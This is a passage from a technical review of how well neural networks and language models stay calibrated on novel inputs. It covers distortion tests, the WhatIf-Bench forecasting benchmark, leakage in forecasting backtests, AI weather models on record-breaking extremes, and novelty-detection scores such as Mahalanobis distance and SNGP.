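In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether networks stay calibrated as their inputs gradually change. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity each. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so they could measure accuracy and calibration at every level.

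Both got worse as the distortion increased. With temperature scaling, expected calibration error (ECE) was low under mild distortion but rose significantly under stronger distortion. Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction, though ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, did better under strong distortion. Networks with twice as many filters were no better than the originals under medium and strong distortion.

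Temperature scaling did worse in a smaller test on handwritten digits. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved the digits, nearly every method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. Most methods gave confident answers on images that weren't digits.

Some newer kinds of network stay better calibrated when images are distorted. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* ran similar distortion tests on ImageNet and found that calibration still generally got worse with distortion. But it deteriorated more slowly for vision transformers, which use attention, and for MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers, both before and after temperature scaling. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that researchers disagree about the calibration of modern networks and that it depends a lot on the family of network. Results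 for older networks are therefore a poor guide to newer ones.

*TrustMix* (2026) describes a better correction that a developer can fit using familiar data alone. At the highest level of distortion, it had or tied for the lowest ECE on all six combinations of network and dataset, including a vision transformer on ImageNet. Other methods sometimes beat it on the logarithmic score. Since ECE can improve without the forecasts becoming more informative, the evidence for this method is promising but mixed.

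### Replayed and novel futures

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, released October 2026) separates familiar from novel cases in forecasting more clearly. It uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to produce 100 time series, then adds the known effects of one to five outside factors, or covariates, to each series. A forecaster receives a history showing how the series responded to several changes in these factors. It also receives the factors' future values and must forecast the series.

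Each history comes with two possible futures: a Replay future, in which the factors return to values from a past event, and a Novel future, in which they go beyond the range in the history. Both futures follow the same history, so a difference in performance must come from the future event. Varying the number of factors and the number and length of past events gave 37,665 tasks.

The score is the percentage by which a forecaster reduces error compared with repeating the last observed value, so a negative score means a larger error. The table shows scores for two language models at high reasoning effort, a model built for time series, and two regression methods.

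| Forecaster | Type | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | Time-series model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | Regression with decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | Regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8's remaining error rose from about 15% to 50% of the error from repeating the last value. TS-ICL nearly matched the language models on Replay futures but fell far behind on Novel ones. TimesFM-3, another time-series model, scored about 35 points above XGBoost on Novel futures, roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replay scores would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing a forecaster for new conditions.

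Novel futures were much harder when several factors went out of range together. The language models Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 75% with one factor, but 19% and 15% with five. The time-series model t0-gamma did best with five, at 27%. The number of factors made little difference on Replay futures, so the drop isn't simply due to more factors being harder to track.

Claude Opus 4.8's score on Novel futures rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events in the history increased from one to as many as 64. Most models gained little from extra events on Replay futures, where a single precedent was often enough.

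The regression scores probably understate what regression can do, because Ashok and colleagues used simple versions without tuning. The benchmark also tests only one kind of novelty, in which the effect of each factor stays fixed. A forecaster that learns the rule can therefore extend it safely, but in real crises the rule often changes too.

WhatIf-Bench provides evidence about accuracy but not about overconfidence. The time-series models gave nine quantiles, but the language models gave only a median, because asking them for many quantiles led to formatting failures. A forecaster whose errors triple on Novel futures could still be calibrated if its ranges also became three times as wide. The published scores don't show whether any forecaster's ranges widened this way.

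### Calibration methods on new tasks and languages

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models' calibration carries over to new question-answering tasks, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects. The table compares each model's ECE without correction, with a temperature fitted on general question-answering data, and with one fitted on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the ECE with CALM, a method that adjusts the model itself during extra training, here also on the general data.

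| Model | No correction | Temperature from general data | Temperature from similar questions | CALM, general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for Llama and Vicuna and better for the other two. For OLMo, it worked almost as well as a temperature fitted on similar questions. A developer could not have predicted from the general data whether it would help or hurt, so developers need to test a borrowed temperature on the new task.

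CALM improved calibration for all four models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Its results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. Both models were worse calibrated after CALM training on the multiple-choice questions themselves, with ECEs of 0.175 and 0.253, than after training on general data. The method transferred well on average, as Jin and colleagues say, but this odd pattern is a reason to be careful about the size of the gain.

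Stopping training early may also keep a model better calibrated. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best early in training and then deteriorated while accuracy barely improved. Their method keeps a copy of the early model and penalizes the final model for moving too far from that copy's predictions. A Llama model trained this way on easy science questions had an ECE of 0.125 on common-sense questions, compared with 0.254 after ordinary training. Its ECE on the easy science questions was 0.017, so its error on the common-sense questions was still more than seven times as high.

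Other methods train the model, or a small program attached to it, to detect doubtful answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, did this without knowing any correct answers. They asked a model each question at least twice and recorded whether the answers agreed. They then trained a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state, and converted the classifier's output into a probability.

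This method still worked well when the language changed. Zollo and colleagues divided maths problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then fitted the method on one group and tested it on the other. ECE averaged 0.076, compared with 0.135 for confidence taken directly from the model's probabilities for the tokens (words or parts of words) in its response. When the method was fitted and tested on different sets of general-knowledge and science questions, the averages were 0.157 and 0.290.

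The advantage almost disappeared between two sets of maths problems, where the averages were 0.095 and 0.101. A simpler version of the method, which only rescales the token probabilities, did worse (0.140) than leaving them unchanged. This simpler version had been better calibrated on familiar data, so a test on the same task would have favoured the version that transfers less well.

In *CALIBER* (2026), Finlay, Kurien and colleagues trained models on maths problems to state one probability of success before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first probability was the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeeded. The target for the second was whether that particular answer was right. When they swapped the targets, a model with seven billion parameters did slightly better on maths, with an expected calibration error of 0.024 instead of 0.028, but worse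 on all three new sets of questions.

The original version transferred better to some tasks than to others. For a model with 30 billion parameters, ECE was 0.022 on maths and 0.025 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It was 0.111 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly only 5% of the time. The training more than halved ECE on SimpleQA, from 0.887, but the model was still badly overconfident. The GPQA figure comes from only 198 questions, each attempted 12 times, so it is less precise than if every answer had been to a different question.

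A constant forecast can pass a calibration test on familiar data. In the same study, Finlay and colleagues tested a rival method they call CoCA-lite, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE rose to 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. A constant confidence of 80.5% would give almost exactly the same four figures. The model was right on 83% of the maths problems, so a constant confidence close to that looked well calibrated until accuracy fell on the other datasets.

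Calibration methods can therefore still work when the task or language changes, but a good score on familiar questions doesn't show which methods will. All these tests also used questions with known answers, and events that haven't happened yet are harder to use in a test.

### Backtesting language models

The best test of a forecaster is to record its predictions and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which the model is supposed to have only information from before a past date and forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which the answer can leak into such a test. Leaks make confident forecasts come true more often than they would in real use, which can hide overconfidence.

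The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 choose only questions that already have answers, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researchers could not have confirmed a "yes" in 2025. A model with access to the test date can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and at least 10% in another revealed the answer in a similar way. Researchers can prevent this by using a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

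Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because the reports seldom mention things that didn't happen. In one set of such questions, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts. Some questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

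This approach can also leave out the novel events that matter most for the test. If a company shuts down early in 2025, reporters write less about it afterwards, so few questions about its later results will come from the news. Yet a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025. The answer would have been zero, and a model that based its prediction on the company's past revenue would probably have been confidently wrong.

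Search engines can also leak later information, because their date filters are unreliable. A page may keep its original date after someone updates it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to dates between January and September 2024, they got a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. The ranking of old pages can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. This kind of leak is probably worst for surprising events, since they cause the biggest changes in what people later consider important.

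Researchers can reduce these leaks by searching an archive of dated news articles with an older or simpler search method, although the search results may be less useful. Filtering out pages that mention later events is less reliable because the filter will miss some of those pages. Filtering can also remove a page whose original version would have misled the forecaster, which makes the forecaster look better than it is.

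A model's training data may also cover events after its official knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and normally denied knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the following month. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because in October the press was already discussing a possible meeting. It is safer to test only on events after the model's release, or at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

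Even without leaks, the winner of a benchmark may have won by gambling. Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. A forecaster who gives 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who answers every question as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible 1 the other half. Because the Brier score is proper, gambling worsens the expected score, here to 0.5, but the gambler still has an even chance of coming first. A ranking based on one election therefore isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

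## Record-breaking weather as a test of extrapolation

Weather is a good field for testing neural predictors on novel events because novelty is easy to measure. Forecasters have decades of global data, so they can tell when a temperature or wind speed exceeds every earlier value, and they learn within days how each forecast turned out. They can also compare the networks with strong physics-based models, which calculate the future atmosphere from equations of motion that stay the same in record-breaking weather. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physical model. The best AI models match or beat the physics-based ones on ordinary days, but researchers disagree about whether they still do when the weather breaks records.

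### A model that never saw a strong cyclone

The cleanest experiment is to delete one kind of event from the training data and then test the model on it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. Because stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, they deleted from the 1979–2015 data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest. They tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

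For a control version, Sun and colleagues removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong cyclone. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and ran each copy from 51 slightly different initial states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions showed pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly regained strength, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. When the starting state was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

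The usual scores did not reveal this. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong cyclones forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the full one.

Strong storms from other regions helped the model only if they had similar dynamics, and low pressure alone wasn't enough. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that storms in that ocean would intensify, in many cases to well below 970 hPa. It was less accurate than the version trained on all the data, but matched it on three of 13 Pacific storms. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, although many in the training data had pressures below 988 hPa. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses instead of from condensing water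 vapour, and their low pressure often comes with weak winds.

FourCastNet gives a single forecast without a probability. But none of the 255 forecasts for Lee produced a Category 5 storm, which we can treat as a rough probability of zero, and Sun and colleagues remark that the model gave no sign of being wrong. This is good evidence of overconfidence, although Sun and colleagues had shrunk the differences between initial states to a tenth of their original size, which probably made the forecasts agree more than those of a properly designed ensemble would. It is harder to explain the agreement between the five separately trained copies this way. The experiment also covers only one fairly old model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but they didn't retrain any.

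### Falling short of the record

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three newer models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real record-breaking weather. They compared them with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Each calendar month has its own records in each grid cell, and cells are about 28 km across at the equator. A heat record for July, for example, is a temperature above every July value for that cell in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The test years were 2018 and 2020. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

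The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES over all cases in 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between forecast and outcome). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while those of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They add that probabilistic AI models "likely face similar" problems, but they didn't test any.

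This evidence is only about accuracy, because a point forecast includes no measure of confidence. A forecast of 36°C for a day that reaches 40°C is four degrees too low, but these models don't give a range around the 36, which is needed to judge whether the forecast was overconfident.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues, in reply to Zhang and colleagues, that even a perfect forecast of the average would fall further short as records are broken by larger margins. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 34°C and 40°C are equally likely, its best forecast is 37°C. Keeping only the cases that turned out extreme discards the lower outcomes that the average rightly included.

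A normal distribution shows how large this effect can be. The average of all outcomes more than a standard deviations above the mean, itself measured in standard deviations above the mean, is

φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ(a) is the share of outcomes below it. For a = 1 this is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.5. For a = 2 it is 2.4 and for a = 3 it is 3.3.

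Suppose the ideal forecast for a set of days is 36°C, the standard deviation is 2°C and the record is 38°C. On days that break the record, the forecast is too low by 3.1 degrees on average. It is too low by 4.7 degrees on days that break the record by at least two degrees, and by 6.6 on days that break it by at least four. The error rises nearly in a straight line with the margin, much like the pattern Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that forecasts were capped. Yet the forecasts in this example have no cap, and the forecaster would predict 45°C if the average were 45°C. Real data mix many places and forecasts, so the curve needn't look exactly like this, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge.

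Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knew everything knowable about each case and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, prompting someone to ask whether the forecast had predicted this. A forecaster judged only by that question does best by always predicting high demand. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome.

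Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing forecasts in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. Selection also cannot explain the whole result, because it lowers the apparent accuracy of *any* forecast that is right on average, including a physics-based one made from the same information. It can explain why the shortfall grows with the margin, but not why HRES falls short by less.

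### Two versions of the truth

For temperature, the choice of reference data may explain much of that difference. No one has perfect weather data for every point on a global grid, so testers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, which estimates the state of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same reference. The table gives the root-mean-square error of two-day forecasts for record-breaking events in ERA5.

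| Records and reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, against ECMWF's analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against ECMWF's analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat records, the AI models are closer to ERA5, which they learned from, while HRES is closer to the ECMWF analysis it starts from. Scoring each against its own reference means comparing 1.42 with 0.87, which favours HRES. The ranking also depends on the reference for cold records. For heat, it still does among cases where both an AI model and HRES forecast a record, so selection by outcome isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with ECMWF's analysis as the only reference, and HRES won that too, as the second row suggests it would.

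The two references differ on which records fell. On this coarser grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records over land in 2020 and ECMWF's analysis has 4,102, but only 2,548 records appear in both. This comparison doesn't show which is closer to the real atmosphere, but weather stations could provide a more independent check.

Wind is the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view, because HRES had smaller errors on the observed records against both references. Part of this advantage could come from selection, since a test that ignores false alarms favors a model that forecasts too many records. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, while ERA5 had 2,676 and GraphCast forecast only 1,210. When HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5 in all three pairings. But ECMWF's analysis has 5,096 wind records, and by that count HRES didn't forecast too many.

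### A score for the tail

A fair test of extremes has to count false alarms as well as missed records. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by keeping every case but scoring only part of each forecast. Ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. The weighted version, as Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, set it out, adds up only those above a chosen value t:

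twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, for z from t upwards

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t, then calculating the ordinary CRPS, gives the same score. The score remains proper as long as the tester chooses t without looking at the outcomes.

Suppose the record is 40°C, and one day in ten reaches 43°C while the others stay below 40°C. A forecaster who always predicts 43°C scores a perfect 0 on record days but 3 on the others, for an average of 2.7. One who never predicts a record scores 3 on record days and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.3. One who gives 43°C a 10% chance every day scores 2.43 and 0.03, for an average of 0.27. The third forecaster has the best average, but the first would rank best if only record days were tested.

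Biegert and colleagues used this score on the same three AI models and HRES for 2020. They converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities with a regression that assumes only that a higher forecast should mean higher outcomes. In most settings, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, even at record-breaking thresholds. A network can therefore underpredict peaks and still be good at identifying which days will be extreme, in which case a statistical correction could recover much of what is missing. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the regression to the same data they scored, so their results show the models' potential rather than their performance on future records. The probabilities also come from the regression, so they don't measure any confidence the models themselves have.

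### Four ensembles beyond the record

An ensemble consists of many forecasts for the same day, and the share of them that break the record is the forecast probability of a new record, which serves as a measure of confidence. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. They used forecasts for land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead, and took the monthly records from ERA5 for 1979–2021. They then moved the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for that month.

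With the threshold set at the record, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores two days ahead were 18.0% to 34.4% better than those of the physics-based IFS-ENS for heat and 33.7% to 40.6% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 1.9% to 10.1% for heat and 8.9% to 16.8% for cold. For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold rose. At two standard deviations beyond the record, it was 55.1% to 61.7% two days ahead and 26.0% to 45.8% ten days ahead. If the AI ensembles' forecasts were capped near past records and those of IFS-ENS were not, we would expect the advantage to shrink as the threshold rose.

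Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the ensembles beat IFS-ENS by 16% to 19% at the record, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse than IFS-ENS. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

The results here also depend on the dataset used to score the forecasts. Against ECMWF's analysis, three of the four ensembles generally did worse than IFS-ENS on heat at the record threshold. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis. But almost all of the ensembles did better than IFS-ENS at thresholds further beyond the record. All the records come from ERA5, which may put IFS-ENS at a disadvantage because its simulated climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that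 this might explain part of the growing advantage over IFS-ENS on heat.

There is also very little data on records broken by the widest margins. Of 5,129 heat records in the 2022 test, only 28 exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations. Each of the 28 is one grid cell at one time, so several may come from the same heatwave.

### Fewer false alarms

Much of the heat gain came from days when no record was set. Two days ahead, at the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over IFS-ENS came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. For the other three ensembles, that share was 54% to 58%. At two standard deviations beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini scored worse than IFS-ENS on the 28 cases that passed that threshold, and their whole advantage came from the other cases. Avoiding false alarms is useful, because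 people stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong. But Zhang and colleagues doubted a different skill, which is forecasting how extreme a record will be when one is set.

Cold records provide better evidence of that skill. At the same depth and lead time, all four AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS on the 203 cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38, roughly half the 0.74 of IFS-ENS (lower is better).

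Van Velthoven and colleagues checked confidence directly by dividing the average forecast probability by the observed frequency. A ratio below 1 means the model assigned records too little probability. For heat two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast two days ahead, the ratio was 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen and 0.68 for WeatherNext 2, so both gave such heat too low a probability. The ratio was 2.22 for U-Cast, 2.52 for GenCast-mini and 8.31 for IFS-ENS, whose probabilities were far too high. WeatherNext 2 also assigned too much probability to wind two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast ten days ahead, with a ratio of 5.32.

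There are too few events for the exact values to mean much, but they don't suggest that AI ensembles generally give unprecedented weather too little probability. A ratio near 1 wouldn't prove that the ensembles are calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The published results don't include a full calibration test.

### Local records with distant analogues

When weather breaks a local record, a global model's training data may still include similar events from elsewhere. In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km across. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead,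 but 44 mm one day ahead.

The training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data in which no such storm outside the Dubai area had more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly and its global accuracy barely changed. They call learning from stronger events in other regions translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local events.

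The experiment shows that the distant storms mattered, but it is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. Capping the rain hides the strong examples, but it also teaches the model that storms of this kind stop at 30 mm. Deleting the examples, as in the cyclone experiment, avoids this but requires retraining the model from scratch, which was too expensive for GraphCast.

GraphCast also underestimated extreme rain that wasn't novel. In the five heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023, 90 to 100 mm fell in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The Dubai study attributes part of the underestimate to smoothing, the tendency of networks to blur small-scale detail. A model may therefore miss a local record because of smoothing rather than a failure to extrapolate, or reach one because its training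 data included a good analogue on another continent. The comparisons by Zhang and Van Velthoven can't separate these explanations, because they define novelty one grid cell at a time. Only the cyclone experiment, in which the model failed, removed the analogues from the whole of the tropics.

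## Checking whether a case has a good analogue

A record temperature is easy to recognize because it is a single quantity with a known history. Most predictors use many features, and a case can be unlike every past case even when each feature is ordinary. For example, a lender's records may include many 19-year-olds and many borrowers with thirty years of employment, but nobody who is both. Developers can look for such cases with a novelty score, which measures how much a case differs from the training data. If they report the score alongside a forecast of 95%, readers can also see whether any past case was similar.

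### Four novelty scores

The simplest novelty score is the classifier's confidence in its prediction, also called the maximum softmax probability. A low value counts as a sign of novelty. This score requires no extra computation, but it fails whenever a network is confident on inputs far from its training data, so it serves mainly as a baseline.

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers z that its last hidden layer computes for each case. To use the Mahalanobis distance, the developer runs the training cases through the finished network and averages the features in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. The developer also computes a table Σ, the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around the class means and how they vary together. The score of a new case is

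M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, this means measuring how many standard deviations each feature is from the class mean, squaring these numbers and adding them up. A gap of 2 therefore counts for more on a feature that barely varies than on one that varies a lot. The score is the smallest total across the classes.

The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume a particular shape for the classes. The developer stores the features of every training case, measures the distance from the new case to each, and takes the k-th smallest as the score. With k above 1, a single odd training case can't make a new case look familiar.

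Feature density measures how common features like z are in the training data. A simple version fits a bell curve N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) to each class and weights it by the class's share π_c of the training cases:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

The novelty score is −log q(z), which is high where the density is low.

### A small example with a threshold

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has only two features, z₁ and z₂. The training data contain four cases of class A, at (−1, −2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 2), and four of class B, at (3, −2), (3, 2), (5, −2) and (5, 2). The class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0). Within each class, z₁ has a variance of 1 and z₂ has a variance of 4. A classifier that fits a bell curve to each class gives B log-odds of 4z₁ − 8, so its confidence depends only on z₁.

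The table compares a new case at (4, 1) with one at (4, 8). The squared Mahalanobis distance of the case at (4, 8) from class B is 0²/1 + 8²/4 = 16.

| Score | Case at (4, 1) | Case at (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.25 | 16 |
| Distance to second-nearest neighbour | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Negative log density | 3.3 | 11.2 |

The developer still has to choose a threshold for the score. The usual method is to score familiar cases that the network did not train on, say 200, and set the threshold so that 190 of them score below it. Training cases would give a threshold that is too low, because networks fit them more closely than new ones. In this example, if familiar cases follow the fitted bell curves, a fraction of about exp(−t/2) have a Mahalanobis score above t, so the threshold is about 6. The case at (4, 8) scores well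 above that, and only about one familiar case in 3,000 would score as high.

This threshold flags 5% of familiar cases by design, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms do. The 5% rate doesn't measure how many novel cases go unnoticed. Benchmarks report that as FPR@95, the share of novel cases that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. They also report AUROC, the probability that a random novel case gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

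### Feature collapse

These scores can only detect differences that the network's features preserve. Suppose a lender's network receives each borrower's debt ratio and the share of the loan in a foreign currency. In the past, that share was always between 0% and 5% and had no effect on defaults. The network can predict past outcomes just as well without it, so training may produce only one feature, z = debt ratio.

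Now a borrower with a debt ratio of 3 applies for a loan entirely in a foreign currency. The network computes z = 3, as it did for a past borrower with the same debt ratio, and gives the same confidence. The distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. The other scores also match the past borrower's, although a fall in the local currency could make this loan impossible to repay.

This is an example of feature collapse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated it with a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network was about 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

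A lender could catch the foreign-currency loan by measuring how far its raw inputs are from those of the loans in the training data. This is a sensible extra check when there are only a handful of meaningful variables. It works poorly for photographs, because moving an object a few pixels changes many pixel values without changing what the picture shows.

### Networks that preserve distance

One remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. For any two inputs x and x′ and their features h(x) and h(x′), the network should satisfy

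L₁ |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ |x − x′|

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The lender's network violates it because two loans with different currencies have features at distance zero. The upper bound prevents trivial changes in the input from moving the features very far.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is the best-known method of this kind. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, designed it for networks with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalization rescales the layer's weights to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g can multiply distances by at most 0.9, it can cancel at most 90% of the gap between two inputs, so at least 10% remains. Over ten such layers, the guaranteed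 share falls to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, so different inputs can't become identical but can become nearly identical.

SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. For a single training case observed without noise, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at d = 0.5 and 0.98 at d = 2. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large datasets, so SNGP uses an approximation that fits into one layer.

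Liu and colleagues justify this design with a worst-case argument. When nothing is known about which of two classes an unfamiliar case belongs to, a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome, and any other forecast could do worse. They prove that the best worst-case forecast mixes the network's own probabilities with an even split, weighted by the probability that the case is familiar. Meinke and Hein's density method has the same form. The weak point is that the network must estimate the probability that the case is familiar, which is why the case's distance from the training data matters.

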